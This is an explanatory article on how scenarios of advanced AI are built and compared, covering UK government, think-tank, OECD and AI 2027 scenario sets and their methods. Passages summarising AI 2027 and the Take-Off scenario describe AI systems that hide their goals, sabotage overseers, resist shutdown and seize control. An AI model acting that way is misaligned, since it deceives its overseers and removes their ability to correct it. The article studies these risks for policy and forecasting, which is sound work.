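# How scenarios of advanced AI are compared: criteria, probabilities and paths to good outcomes

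## What does it mean to compare scenarios of advanced AI?

Scenario comparison means writing several accounts of how the future could unfold and judging them side by side. Planners have long used it for war, energy and the climate. In the past few years, governments, think tanks and AI researchers have applied it to advanced AI, meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. Their scenarios range from a modest rise in office productivity to human extinction.

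Three recent documents show how widely these scenarios vary. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) tells the story of an American company whose AI systems take over its research and then begin to work against it. *AI Scenarios 2030* (Government Office for Science, June 2026), written for UK policymakers, sketches five worlds at the end of the decade. In *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), from the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese governments hold back superintelligence until 2040. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task, including chess, coding, strategy, persuasion and science.

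All three have dates, causes and endings, and a casual reader could take them for rival answers to one question. They aren't.

### Scenario, forecast and plan

A scenario is a concrete, internally consistent account of one way the future could unfold, including its causes and its end state. Hannah Kosow and Robert Gaßner, in the German Development Institute's *Methods of future and scenario analysis* (2008), use the term "conceptual future" for a picture of a later world without the history that led to it. "In 2035 nobody needs to work" is a conceptual future. It becomes a scenario once the writer adds how the jobs disappeared, who owned the machines and who paid people's living costs. To be consistent, a scenario in which AI developers run out of computing power in 2028 and double their pace in 2029 must explain how they did so.

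For example, in Slow Burn, the first of the five UK scenarios, AI progress slows after 2028 because computing power and good training data run short. Organisations limit what AI systems may do alone, and the economy gains little. The Government Office for Science does not claim that this will happen, as it put estimates of likelihood outside the scope of the work.

A forecast states what will happen, or how probable it is, and later events can support or contradict it. For example, *AI 2027* predicts that in early 2027 a leading company will have an AI that can do any coding task its best engineer can do, faster and more cheaply. It states near the top of the page, "Our goal is predictive accuracy", but this did not mean accuracy in every detail. Kokotajlo, one of its authors, hoped that the story would "rhyme with reality", as he put it in an introduction reposted on the Effective Altruism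 Forum.

According to a note added after publication, the year in the title of "AI 2027" was its authors' modal year for human-level general AI, meaning the single most likely one. Their medians were somewhat later, so the title should not be read as "probably by 2027." For example, if 2027 had a 20 percent chance and every other year had less, the cumulative probability might still not pass 50 percent until 2030. These numbers are invented, but Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was in fact 2030.

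A plan is a set of actions that someone should take to reach a goal. *Plan A*, for example, recommends that the US and China agree to slow AI development and use the extra years to make superintelligence safe. The AI Futures Project calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". *Introducing Plan A* (2026), on Scott Alexander's blog, more bluntly calls it "a wish list". News coverage sometimes describes the plan differently. Axios' *First look* (2026) uses "prescription" in its text but "warning" in its headline.

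Whether a scenario is a forecast or a plan determines which objections matter. The objection that governments will never take a certain step would refute a forecast that they will. It is much weaker against a plan, unless the odds are so low that the effort would be more useful elsewhere. A stronger objection to a plan is that it would fail even if governments carried it out, because every plan includes a factual claim about what its steps would cause.

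### RAND, Shell and the distrust of forecasts

Scenario work began in the late 1940s, when Herman Kahn, a young analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American defence research institute, started telling brief stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons, as strategy+business recounts. Kahn and Anthony Wiener later described scenarios as hypothetical sequences of events for "focusing attention on causal processes and decision points". By the end of the 1960s, companies such as General Electric and Royal Dutch Shell had taken up the method. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) reports the complaint of Pierre Wack, who helped to found scenario planning at Shell, that forecasts tend to fail just before the large shifts that make whole strategies obsolete, which is when a company needs them most. Wack argued that hiring better forecasters would not help, because the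 past does not contain one right projection. Shell's planners became famous for having seen in 1972 that an energy crisis was coming, and the method spread from there into public policy.

The UK scenarios clearly belong to this tradition, but *AI 2027* fits awkwardly because it is predictive. According to *Scenario types and techniques* (2006), a guide to the field, Kahn and Wiener would have refused to call predictive work a "scenario". Many practitioners now use the word that way, and the AI literature has followed them.

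### Possible, plausible, probable and preferable futures

Futures researchers sort stories about the future by the kind of claim that goes with them. Voros (2017), in *The Futures Cone, use and history*, gives the usual vocabulary:

- A *possible* future might happen, perhaps only with knowledge that nobody has yet. Voros's example is warp drive.
- A *plausible* future could happen given how people now understand physics and society.
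- A *probable* future is likely to happen, usually because current trends point to it.
- A *preferable* future is one that somebody thinks ought to happen.

Probable futures are a subset of plausible futures, which are a subset of possible ones. Preferable futures cut across these categories, since a person can prefer a future that is already on its way or one that others find absurd. Voros treats all of these as judgements that people make in the present and later revise. For example, people once considered a Moon landing preposterous, then projected that it would happen, and it did.

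A related split concerns where the writer starts. An exploratory scenario starts from present conditions and asks what could happen. A normative scenario starts from a desired outcome and asks how people could reach it. Van Notten, Rotmans and colleagues (2003), in *An updated scenario typology*, give the example of POSSUM, a transport project whose researchers first set goals for sustainable transport in 2020 and then looked for strategies that would lead there. (Usage wobbles a little. Van Notten and colleagues also file descriptions of *probable* futures under "normative", whereas the German Development Institute's handbook ties probabilities mainly to exploratory work.)

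*Scenario types and techniques* classifies scenarios by what the user wants to know: what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a target. *AI 2027* fits the first type, the UK set the second and *Plan A* the third. But *AI 2027* only partly fits its type, because its two endings were written by different methods. The "race" ending was developed forward, period by period, from whatever seemed most plausible, without a fixed outcome. The "slowdown" ending returns to the same branching point and follows what would most likely leave humans in control. This second method is normative because it fixes the outcome in advance, even though the document as a whole aims at prediction. *AI 2027* still does not recommend the slowdown ending as a roadmap.

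Exploratory work also reflects values, because someone has to choose which factors to include. For AI, an important choice is whether to include government intervention. The Government Office for Science left all UK government intervention out of its scenarios so that officials could test policies against them, whereas *Plan A* consists almost entirely of intervention. Anyone who compares the worst UK scenario with *Plan A* and prefers *Plan A* is therefore partly just comparing inaction with action.

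### The parts of a scenario

A scenario has starting conditions, drivers, a path and an end state. Guides for practitioners, such as the one from the Dutch environmental assessment agency (PBL), add a base year and a time horizon. Take-Off, the most extreme of the UK scenarios, shows how these parts fit together.

The starting conditions are those of early 2026, when the best models could complete software tasks about 12 hours long roughly half the time. The drivers, or forces that move the story forward, are fast technical progress and an arms race between the US and China in which developers give safety a low priority. Along the path, from 2029, leading AI systems outperform human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and they acquire unintended, concealed goals in training. In the end state, in 2030, these AI systems have significant control over critical systems and can coordinate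 with one another.

A pathway is the sequence of events and decisions that leads from today to an outcome, which is the state of the world when the scenario ends. It is useful to distinguish the two because one pathway can fork very late and lead to different outcomes. In *AI 2027*, both endings share the same events until the autumn of 2027, when a committee must decide whether to keep using an AI system that seems to be sabotaging its overseers. CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures* gives each of its five core scenarios two endings.

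A scenario's outcome also depends on the year in which the writer ends it. The Slow Burn scenario looks calm in 2030, but in its outlook to 2040, the Government Office for Science warns that a sudden breakthrough after a quiet decade could find institutions unprepared, and that China could overtake the US.

### Classes of outcome

Scenarios used to make decisions are often graded. Van Notten and colleagues list the usual labels, including "high road", "middle-of-the-road" and "doom". For AI, a single middle category hides too much, and four classes work better.

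| Class | State of the world | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Immense harm, at worst permanent | The race ending of *AI 2027* |
| Neutral | AI changes little for better or worse | Slow Burn |
| Middling | No catastrophe, but far short of what was achievable | Transformation Economy |
| Good | Much of what was achievable, with people still in control | Augmented Growth |

The most extreme catastrophic scenarios are existential catastrophes, which means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The latter includes scenarios in which people survive but can never recover, for example under a tyranny that nobody can remove.

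Misaligned takeover, in which AI systems with goals their makers did not intend gain lasting control over human affairs, is one route to it. *AI 2027* describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that trains a system named Agent-4 mostly to succeed at difficult tasks and only a little to be honest. Outside a narrow range of checkable questions, the training process cannot distinguish honest answers from those that merely look honest, so it reinforces both. Agent-4 develops drives to continue AI research, gain influence and avoid shutdown. OpenBrain then relies on it to design the next model, Agent-5, and Agent-4 tries to make Agent-5 loyal to itself. Control passes without force because people keep handing work to a system they cannot check.

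AI takeover and existential catastrophe overlap but are not the same. A pandemic could end humanity with no AI in charge, and a small group of people with obedient AI could permanently shut everyone else out of power. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes *AI 2027* as ending in extinction or "an irreversible concentration of power". On that reading, even an ending in which humans stay in control may not count as good.

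The distinction between neutral and middling scenarios causes more confusion, because people use "neutral" for both. Slow Burn is neutral because relatively little changes. AI systems write nearly all code, but job losses stay within certain roles and sectors, and the long-run economic effect may resemble that of information technology in the 1990s. Transformation Economy is middling because it combines large benefits with large harms. Productivity rises dramatically, medicine improves, and the systems are generally safe, but AI displaces a large share of cognitive workers by 2030 and most of the profits flow out of the UK.

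A single score can hide this, as a made-up example shows. Suppose today's world scores 0 and the best achievable one scores 100. "Neutral" rates a future relative to today's world, while "middling" rates it relative to what people could have had. Slow Burn might bring gains of 8 and losses of 3, for a net 5. Transformation Economy might bring gains of 60 and losses of 55, also a net 5, but the two worlds would be very different. In the first, most of the benefit may still be available later. In the second, jobs, money and power have already moved, and the people who gained from the move have reason to resist its reversal.

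The Government Office for Science does not grade its scenarios this way, and the placings are debatable. Someone who cares more about medical breakthroughs than employment could move the Transformation Economy scenario up a class.

### Three questions a comparison can ask

Scenarios can be compared by how likely they are, how good they are, or how a given policy fares in each. Judging how likely a scenario is requires evidence about trends and causes, while judging how good it is requires a view about what matters. Testing a policy means assuming each scenario happens and working out what the policy would do, so the UK scenarios can be used for this even though they include no probabilities.

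Scenarios can rank differently on likelihood than on desirability. *AI 2027* presents its "race" ending as the more plausible continuation, but states that the "slowdown" choice is better. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about superintelligence, calls the race ending the only realistic path in the document and finds "wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown ending.

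*Plan A* shows the same gap in numbers. Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained*, a summary from Japan, reports that the AI Futures Project gives its own recommended plan a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening, and an all-out race 25 to 50 percent. It is consistent to recommend the less likely course, just as a doctor may advise a patient to stop smoking while expecting that the patient won't. Such probabilities are hard to estimate because the advice is meant to change them. According to the German Development Institute's handbook, writers of normative scenarios seldom attach probabilities because they assume that people's efforts can change the odds.

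The policy question puts the scenarios in yet another order, which depends on the policy. A legal power to shut down dangerous AI systems in an emergency would rarely be used in Slow Burn, where security measures contain most harms. In Take-Off, the worst of these scenarios, it could be the most valuable law in the country, provided that officials used it before the systems gained too much control over whatever a shutdown depends on. A retraining scheme for office workers would help most in Augmented Growth, the best of these scenarios, where many new jobs appear for people to retrain for. It would do almost nothing about the main danger in Take-Off.

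## How is a set of comparable scenarios built?

Scenarios are comparable when they differ in known ways. If one writer describes office jobs in 2030 and another describes a war over Taiwan, a reader can't tell whether the endings differ because of the technology, the politics or the writers' interests. Scenario teams therefore first choose which factors may vary, then describe all of them in every scenario. They give each factor a scale, combine values from different factors, discard the combinations that make no sense, and write up a few that contrast.

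The UK government has built two sets of comparable scenarios. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) quickly put together the older set, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), in 2023 for that November's AI Safety Summit, with help from more than 70 experts. The June 2026 edition revises that set.

### Choosing the factors and their scales

The team looked for critical uncertainties, factors that were both highly important and highly uncertain. In 2023 it thought it fairly safe to assume that the best models would keep improving and that a few companies would stay at or near the front, so it made both part of every scenario. Desk research and workshops produced 27 smaller uncertainties, such as self-improvement, public sentiment and reliance on global supply chains, which the team grouped into five critical uncertainties: capability, access, safety, use and geopolitics.

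For each of the five, the team wrote an axis with two plausible but extreme outcomes for 2030. On the capability axis, AI systems at the low end respond only when people call on them, while those at the high end act without human input, improve themselves and set their own goals. GO-Science admitted that having only two outcomes per axis was an unrealistic simplification, but accepted it to keep the number of scenarios manageable.

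The 2026 edition has six axes, each with a five-point scale. Peer reviewers had objected that "use" mixed up how widely people use AI with what it does to their jobs, so the Government Office for Science gave labour displacement its own axis.

| Axis | A score of 1 | A score of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Progress slows; AI struggles with long, open-ended tasks | AI outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive tasks |
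| Distribution and access | A few companies and countries monopolise the best systems | Many compete, and everyone can afford the best systems |
| Security | AI often evades control; misuse is severe and widespread | AI acts as intended; misuse is rarer and milder |
| Adoption | Use is regular but patchy, and AI has little autonomy | AI runs through the economy and daily life, with much autonomy |
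| Labour displacement | AI mostly helps workers and creates many roles | AI mostly replaces workers and creates few roles |
| Global cooperation | Rivalry brings conflict and broken supply chains | Rivalry persists, but nations share standards |

The ends of each scale are relative to 2026. A 1 on capability still means AI substantially better than today's, and even a 5 on security leaves some malicious use. A high score is not always good, since most people would welcome a 5 on security but dread a 5 on labour displacement.

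### From 32 combinations to five stories

Five axes with two ends each give 32 combinations. The 2023 team narrowed these down by checking which ends of different axes could not sensibly occur together. This takes 40 judgements, four for each of the ten pairs of axes. Thirteen combinations remained. Experts then voted, and the team used the votes to choose five that were "sufficiently diverse and interesting".

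Scenarios chosen because they are diverse and interesting may not reflect which outcomes are likely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that four of the 13 scenarios were versions of moderate progress with a combined probability of 60 percent, and the other nine shared the remaining 40 percent. An expert who wants variety will choose one of the four and fill the other places from the nine. A reader who treats the five published scenarios as equally likely will then give moderate progress a probability of 20 percent instead of 60. This does little harm if officials only want to know whether a policy would survive in each scenario, but a lot of harm if they use the share of scenarios that end badly as a risk estimate.

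The team brought back intermediate values and wrote full narratives only after the selection. In the 2026 edition, every narrative has a summary, a score on each axis with an explanation, and an outlook to 2040. The Government Office for Science also compared adoption with historical cases to show readers what a score of 1 or 4 means. Businesses in Slow Burn adopt AI about as fast as they adopted electricity in the early twentieth century. Adoption is modelled on the internet in Open Frontier and on the smartphone in Augmented Growth. In the last two scenarios, adoption is faster than any precedent.

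| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

(These are the scores in the narratives. An annex to the same edition gives Slow Burn a 2 on distribution.)

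Slow Burn and Open Frontier have the same capability score but turn out very differently. In Open Frontier, open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify, almost match the best proprietary ones. Small firms gain cheap access to strong AI, but so do criminals, who can strip out the safeguards and automate hacking campaigns that last for weeks. Comparing the two scenarios is useful for anyone who thinks slow progress would make AI safe.

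The scores are less detailed than the scenarios, though. The security axis covers both AI systems that escape control and people who misuse obedient ones. In Take-Off, the leading system hides its goals from its operators but is hard for outsiders to manipulate, so the scenario's score of 1 mostly reflects loss of control. A world with obedient AI and widespread bioterrorism could also score 1, but it would need quite different laws.

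### Leaving out UK policy, and adding a better future

The 2023 scenarios exclude UK policy so that officials can test policies against them. Most of the experts GO-Science consulted thought that good outcomes would require policy, so the team deliberately left out any largely benign scenario. In the introduction, the team warned that a better future was possible and that the UK government doing nothing until 2030 was implausible, but readers could easily forget this warning after five gloomy scenarios.

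In 2026 the Government Office for Science added a scenario called Augmented Growth to give "a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities". In this scenario, AI can do most of what a remote worker does, but law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks, and firms mostly use AI to produce more rather than to cut staff. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy both have strong AI and wide adoption, so they would have looked much alike on the old "use" axis. The new axis for labour displacement made them easier to tell apart.

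The Augmented Growth scenario departs slightly from the no-policy rule because it depends on shared safety standards, which the EU and the Five Eyes nations, including the UK, set up after some dangerous incidents. If an official wanted to test a British campaign for international standards, the baseline would already include part of the result.

### The arithmetic of morphological analysis

Morphological analysis means listing the possible values of every factor and discarding combinations whose values contradict each other. It is practical because most contradictions are between two values, so the analyst can check pairs instead of whole scenarios.

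Six axes with five values each give 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. Reading them all at one minute each would take a team about 260 hours. The same axes form only 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 pairs, and each pair of axes has 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of values, which makes 15 × 25 = 375 judgements. At the same speed, the team could make them in a little over six hours.

Rejecting one pair of values removes many combinations. Suppose the team decides that capability 1 cannot occur with labour displacement 5, because weak AI could not replace most workers. The other four axes can each take any of five values, so this removes 5⁴ = 625 combinations. If the team also rejects adoption 1 with displacement 5, that pair appears in 625 combinations too, but 125 of them have capability 1 and were already removed, so the two judgements together remove 1,125.

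The UK team did not need this calculation in 2026 because it kept most of the themes from 2023 and rewrote the stories around the new scores. The calculation matters more to anyone building a set from scratch or checking whether the five scenarios leave out something important.

### Cross-impact balances

Two values can be compatible and still be unlikely to last together. *Cross-impact balances* (Weimer-Jehle, 2006) sets out a method that deals with this. The Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* describes it as a way to find possible stable futures in systems with many interdependent variables. Analysts list the factors and the states each can take, then score how strongly each state promotes or inhibits every state of the other factors. The scores come from the literature, experts or the analysts' own estimates. ZIRIUS, a research centre at the University of Stuttgart,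 maintains software for the method called ScenarioWizard, according to its page *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab*.

A small invented example has three factors with two states each: AI progress (slow or fast), adoption (low or high) and international cooperation (weak or strong). Each number shows whether the state on the left promotes (positive) or works against (negative) the state at the top.

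| If this holds | Fast progress | High adoption | Strong cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | – | −2 | +1 |
| Fast progress | – | +2 | −2 |
| Low adoption | −1 | – | 0 |
| High adoption | +1 | – | 0 |
| Weak cooperation | +2 | −1 | – |
| Strong cooperation | −1 | +1 | – |

The table leaves out the scores that slow progress, low adoption and weak cooperation receive, because they are the scores of their opposites with the signs reversed. The +2 from weak cooperation to fast progress reflects an arms race, and the −1 next to it reflects buyers' distrust of foreign systems.

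To test a combination, the analyst adds up the influences on each factor. In the combination of fast progress, high adoption and weak cooperation, fast progress receives +1 from high adoption and +2 from weak cooperation, for a total of +3. High adoption receives +2 and −1, for a total of +1. Strong cooperation receives −2 and 0, for a total of −2, so cooperation should be weak, as it is in this combination. The combination is consistent because every factor is in the state that the others push it towards.

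If cooperation is strong instead and everything else stays the same, the combination fails. The total for strong cooperation is still −2, so the pressure of fast progress would break the cooperation down. Morphological analysis would probably have kept this combination, because fast progress and strong cooperation do not contradict each other. The only other combination of the eight that passes is slow progress, low adoption and strong cooperation.

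Changing a single number can change which worlds are in the set. Suppose one expert argues that rival governments would ban each other's AI, and the team changes the effect of weak cooperation on high adoption from −1 to −3. The total for high adoption under fast progress and weak cooperation falls to +2 − 3 = −1. A world of fast progress and *low* adoption then replaces the world of fast progress and high adoption.

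Experts on AI may not even agree on whether a score should be positive or negative. The Government Office for Science uses words rather than numbers to describe how its six uncertainties affect one another, and several entries include opposing effects. For example, competition between countries encourages them to neglect security, but poor security could also frighten them into cooperating. The second effect produces the international standards in the Augmented Growth scenario. A table with one score per cell would have to average the two effects or drop one.

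A combination that fails the test may still be well worth aiming for. In the example, fast progress with strong cooperation fails because the table has no factor for governments working to maintain a treaty. An analyst could add one and run the test again.

A combination judged inconsistent may still happen. *Using Cross-Impact Analysis for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* argues that versions of cross-impact analysis without probabilities are a poor fit for risk assessment, where an estimate should err on the high side. If analysts discard a dangerous future as inconsistent, they leave its risk out of the total.

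### The two-by-two grid

Many organisations use a simpler method. They choose two uncertainties, take two outcomes for each, and write one story for each of the four combinations. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) uses the advance of AI and the development of workers' skills. In its Supercharged Progress scenario, AI advances exponentially and most people are ready for it.

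A two-by-two grid is easy to remember and draw, and there is nothing to filter if all four scenarios make sense. But it leaves out every factor that isn't on an axis. If the UK team had used only capability and adoption, Augmented Growth (capability 3, adoption 4) and Transformation Economy (capability 3, adoption 5) would have been neighbours or the same scenario, even though they score 2 and 4 on labour displacement, and 5 and 1 on global cooperation. The writer of a grid has to choose values for those other factors by hand, and the reader can't see how the writer chose them.

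### Five scenarios with two endings each

*The future of AI* (July 2025), from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), sorts its scenarios by whether AI research speeds itself up or levels off, and by whether one actor dominates development or several compete. This grid is based on a much larger framework.

The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI, and cut them to nine that were as causally independent as possible. It then turned each into a yes-or-no question with a threshold. For example, the answer for "Automated AI R&D" is yes if AI agents can make the whole research process at least three times faster. These questions are stricter than the UK scales, on which two careful readers could disagree about whether a world should score 3 or 4.

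The Centre cut job losses from its list because it saw them mainly as a consequence of how autonomous AI becomes, while the UK team made them an axis. Strong AI with few job losses is therefore a separate future in the UK set, but could only be a detail within a story in the Centre's framework. Neither choice is wrong, but each determines which futures readers see. The right axes also depend on who is using the scenarios. When the UK's health department adapted the government scenarios, it assumed high capability throughout, because it wanted to know how the health system would deploy strong AI, not whether strong AI would exist.

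Nine yes-or-no questions give 2⁹ = 512 combinations, and rejecting any one pair of answers removes 128 of them, a quarter of the total. The Centre rejected an arms race between the US and China without automated AI research, on the grounds that governments would not see AI as urgent enough. Some of its rules needed three answers. One developer can't be a year ahead of all its competitors while the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one, unless an international agreement has changed who develops AI. (A Chinese front-runner would also fit both definitions, a case the rule seems to overlook.)

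The Centre also dropped the combination in which anyone can download a powerful model and nobody misuses it on a large scale. Its reasons were unrelated to consistency, and it did not consider this future improbable. It wanted fewer scenarios and thought misuse more relevant to policy. Readers who notice that powerful open models tend to bring disaster in these scenarios could easily mistake this editorial choice for a finding.

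The surviving combinations fell into about ten groups, which the Centre revised using comments from 20 outside experts. The final five scenarios are Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off. Some of the paired endings came from disagreement. The Centre had assumed that an arms race would lead to open conflict, but some experts expected a long standoff, so the Centre wrote both endings.

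In Plateau, for example, the two endings share the same events until 2027, when a fictional company starts a training run with five times the computing power of any earlier public model. In "A bright winter", the run disappoints. AI shares crash, investors leave, and by 2029 people have cheap, useful tools and have had time to get used to them. In "Decentralised mayhem", the run succeeds. A rival matches it within months and openly releases its own model, with safeguards that a research collective breaks by December. Automated attacks then overwhelm small companies and local governments.

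Endings that fork from the same scenario make it easier to see what caused the difference in outcome. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy differ on five of six axes, so the scores don't show which axis caused the worse outcome. The two Plateau endings differ at first only in whether one training run works, and, surprisingly, the failure leads to the better ending. Other differences follow, because the outcome also depends on someone releasing a model and someone breaking its safeguards.

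The Centre also estimated the computing power of the largest training run and the score on a test of AI research skills for every scenario. It assumed that computing power would initially grow by a factor of 2.5 a year in Plateau and 3.5 a year in Take-off. It advised readers to compare the trends rather than rely on any single figure.

### Varying only the pace of progress

Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) took a narrower approach in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Their four scenarios are Progress Stalls, Progress Slows, Progress Continues and Progress Accelerates. They assign no probabilities and conclude that the evidence cannot rule out any of them.

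Each scenario has scores for nine AI abilities, including language, problem solving, creativity and physical manipulation, on a scale where 5 is roughly human level. AI systems in late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all nine. If progress continues, most scores reach 4 by 2030, while social interaction and the two robotic abilities rise only from 2 to 3. Each scenario also specifies the length of task that AI can complete in about half of its attempts, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. For software engineering in mid-2030, this is 4 hours if progress stalls, 2 days if it slows, and 24 days if it continues.

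The lowest of these figures was soon out of date. Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025, and by February 2026, when their paper appeared, the best models could already handle software tasks of about 12 hours. Progress could still stall, but only at a higher level than the paper describes.

The scenarios in a set like this are easy to compare because only the capability of AI changes. A government can use the set to see how capable AI might be, but not who controls the systems, whether they are safe or how countries treat one another. It works best as one axis of a larger set. The UK edition has a similar axis with three levels of capability, which resemble the OECD's upper three, and no scenario in which progress stops.

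This resemblance is weak evidence that both teams are right, because the field is small and its scenario sets share people as well as ideas. Hamish Hobbs, who drafted the OECD paper, also advised on the UK edition and contributed to the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, appears among the experts for both the UK and the Centre.

### Futures that fall between the scenarios

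When two factors usually rise together, a team that can include only five scenarios will tend to pick ones in which they do. The UK set, for example, has no scenario in which AI is strong but people hardly use it. Every 2026 scenario with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of 4 or 5.

The Government Office for Science generally assumed that better AI would be more reliable and so more widely used, but it acknowledges that restricted access, law, regulation or culture could hold adoption back, and that fewer people would then lose their jobs. The 2023 set included such a case, the scenario Unpredictable Advanced AI, which scored 5 on capability and only 2 on use. In 2026 the team merged it into Take-Off because the two overlapped, and gave Take-Off a 4 on adoption.

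Hobbs and colleagues had a similar problem, since their main scenarios assume that different abilities keep improving at their current relative rates. To each scenario they added two variants in which this assumption fails. In "Forgetful AI", for example, progress continues but systems remain poor at learning new things after training, which also holds back their social skills and problem solving. The same fix would work for the UK set. A version of Augmented Growth with adoption at 2 would take about a page to write and would show a ministry which of its plans depend on people using the technology.

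The 2026 set also has no scenario in which AI outperforms experts at nearly everything and stays under human control, a gap that bears more directly on good outcomes. Its only scenario with a 5 on capability has a 1 on security. The office has a reason for pairing these scores, since safety measures tend to lag behind when capability improves quickly. In the 2023 set, Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge combined a 5 on capability with a 4 on safety, although a 5 on capability meant something less extreme then.

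## Which criteria are used to judge an AI future?

The UK scores show how the five scenarios differ, but not which of them is best. Descriptive axes cover what a world is like, such as how capable its AI is or how widely people use it, while evaluative criteria cover how good it is in some respect, such as how safe, fair or free it is. The two are easy to confuse, especially on a chart.

### Why a radar chart does not rank futures

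The Government Office for Science scores each scenario on six axes and plots the scores as a polygon on a radar chart. A bigger polygon does not mean a better future. In Take-Off, AI systems with hidden goals control critical systems, yet its scores add up to 18, the same as Transformation Economy and more than Open Frontier (16) or Slow Burn (13). More than half of Take-Off's points come from capability and labour displacement.

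The area of the polygon is even less informative, because it depends on the order of the axes. Each pair of neighbouring scores forms a triangle with the centre, and the triangle's area is proportional to the product of the two scores. These products add up to 10 + 2 + 4 + 20 + 5 + 5 = 46 for Take-Off and 26 for Slow Burn. Reordering Take-Off's axes could lower its total to 37 or raise it to 62 without changing any of its scores.

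Ranking futures requires deciding which direction on each axis is good. The office's written description of the Slow Burn chart calls the scenario "weak in Capability, Adoption and especially Displacement", although weak displacement means that fewer people lose their jobs. Greater capability can be good or bad, since the same skills can cure diseases or help criminals. The office acknowledges that its axes do not focus on some things people care about, such as loneliness, inequality and the quality of jobs.

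The office leaves officials to rank the scenarios, asking them which is "best" for the UK, or for the objective they are responsible for, and why.

### Twelve desiderata for superintelligence

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) offer a much broader list of criteria for a world in which superintelligence is on its way. They group these "desiderata", or desirable qualities, under four headings.

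| Heading | What a good plan would provide |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | Fast progress; safe AI; drastic action if nothing else would prevent a global catastrophe; little chaos |
| Allocation | Benefits for everyone exposed to the risk; at least a little support for many different values; no needless upheaval in who holds wealth and power |
| Population | No mistreatment of sentient digital minds; coordinated decisions about creating new beings |
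| Process | Wise and technically competent decision-makers; the ability to act fast or to slow AI down; rules that can adapt |

Bostrom and colleagues ask how the arrival of superintelligence should change the priorities of people with different political and moral views, without trying to settle whose views are right. They call this a "vector field" approach, after the mathematical term for a set of arrows, one at every point in a space. Here each point is a political position, and its arrow shows which way that position should move. For example, someone who gives economic equality an emphasis of X today should give it f(X) in the new circumstances. If f adds the same amount to every X, a socialist and a libertarian should both care more about equality than they do now, though they will still disagree about it.

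Bostrom and colleagues argue on grounds of fairness that the benefits of AI should be shared. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would still be exposed to the risk of extinction from it, so in their view anyone who cares about fairness at all should want her to receive some of the gains.

Superintelligence could also make generosity very cheap. Bostrom and colleagues imagine an economy so large that 5 percent of it could pay everyone on Earth $40,000 a year. For the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018, this would cost about $300 trillion a year, so the world economy would have to reach about $6 quadrillion, or 50 to 75 times its size at the time. That is about six doublings. World output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, and at that rate six doublings would take about two centuries, but superintelligence might shorten this enormously.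 In a world that rich, whether the wealthy gave anything at all would matter more than whether they gave 1 percent or 10 percent. Bostrom and colleagues call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the symbol mathematicians use for a tiny positive number.

Some familiar criteria, such as consent, might stop working. People usually accept a deal as legitimate if both sides agreed to it. But an AI that could persuade almost anyone of almost anything could get people to agree to terrible deals. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that consent might then count only if the person had a qualified AI adviser of their own.

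Several of the desiderata conflict. Fast progress can leave less time for safety work. Preventing a global catastrophe might require worldwide surveillance or a single world authority, which would concentrate power. Bostrom and colleagues do not claim that the list is complete, and they give no weights, so readers can use the list to see what a plan neglects but not to rank two plans that neglect different things.

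### Four scenarios compared by their dangers

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team, uses only four criteria, all of them dangers. Loss of control means AI disempowers humanity in pursuit of its own goals. Misuse means people cause a catastrophe with AI, for example by making biological weapons. War means AI-related conflict between great powers. Lock-in means harmful values or conditions become permanent, as under a stable global dictatorship.

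The team applied these criteria to four ways in which the world might respond to advanced AI:

- In Off Switch and Halt, countries build the means to stop frontier AI development and eventually use them, perhaps for decades, until researchers have good reason to think that it is safe to continue.
- In US National Project, the American government races to build advanced AI and take control of its development worldwide.
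- In Light-Touch, private companies carry on with little regulation, much as they did in 2025.
- In Threat of Sabotage, countries keep AI development slow by threatening to sabotage each other's projects.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
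| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The team concluded that every scenario except the halt carries an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. It rated the risk of misuse high in the Light-Touch scenario because it expects companies to release very capable models openly, and because biological weapons seem easier to make than to defend against. A national project would keep such models away from terrorists, but it could also start an arms race or help someone seize power.

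These ratings depend heavily on the team's belief that loss of control is the default result of building superintelligence soon. A reader who expects AI to be fairly easy to control would lower both "high" ratings in the first column, and the choice between the scenarios would then depend much more on war, misuse and lock-in.

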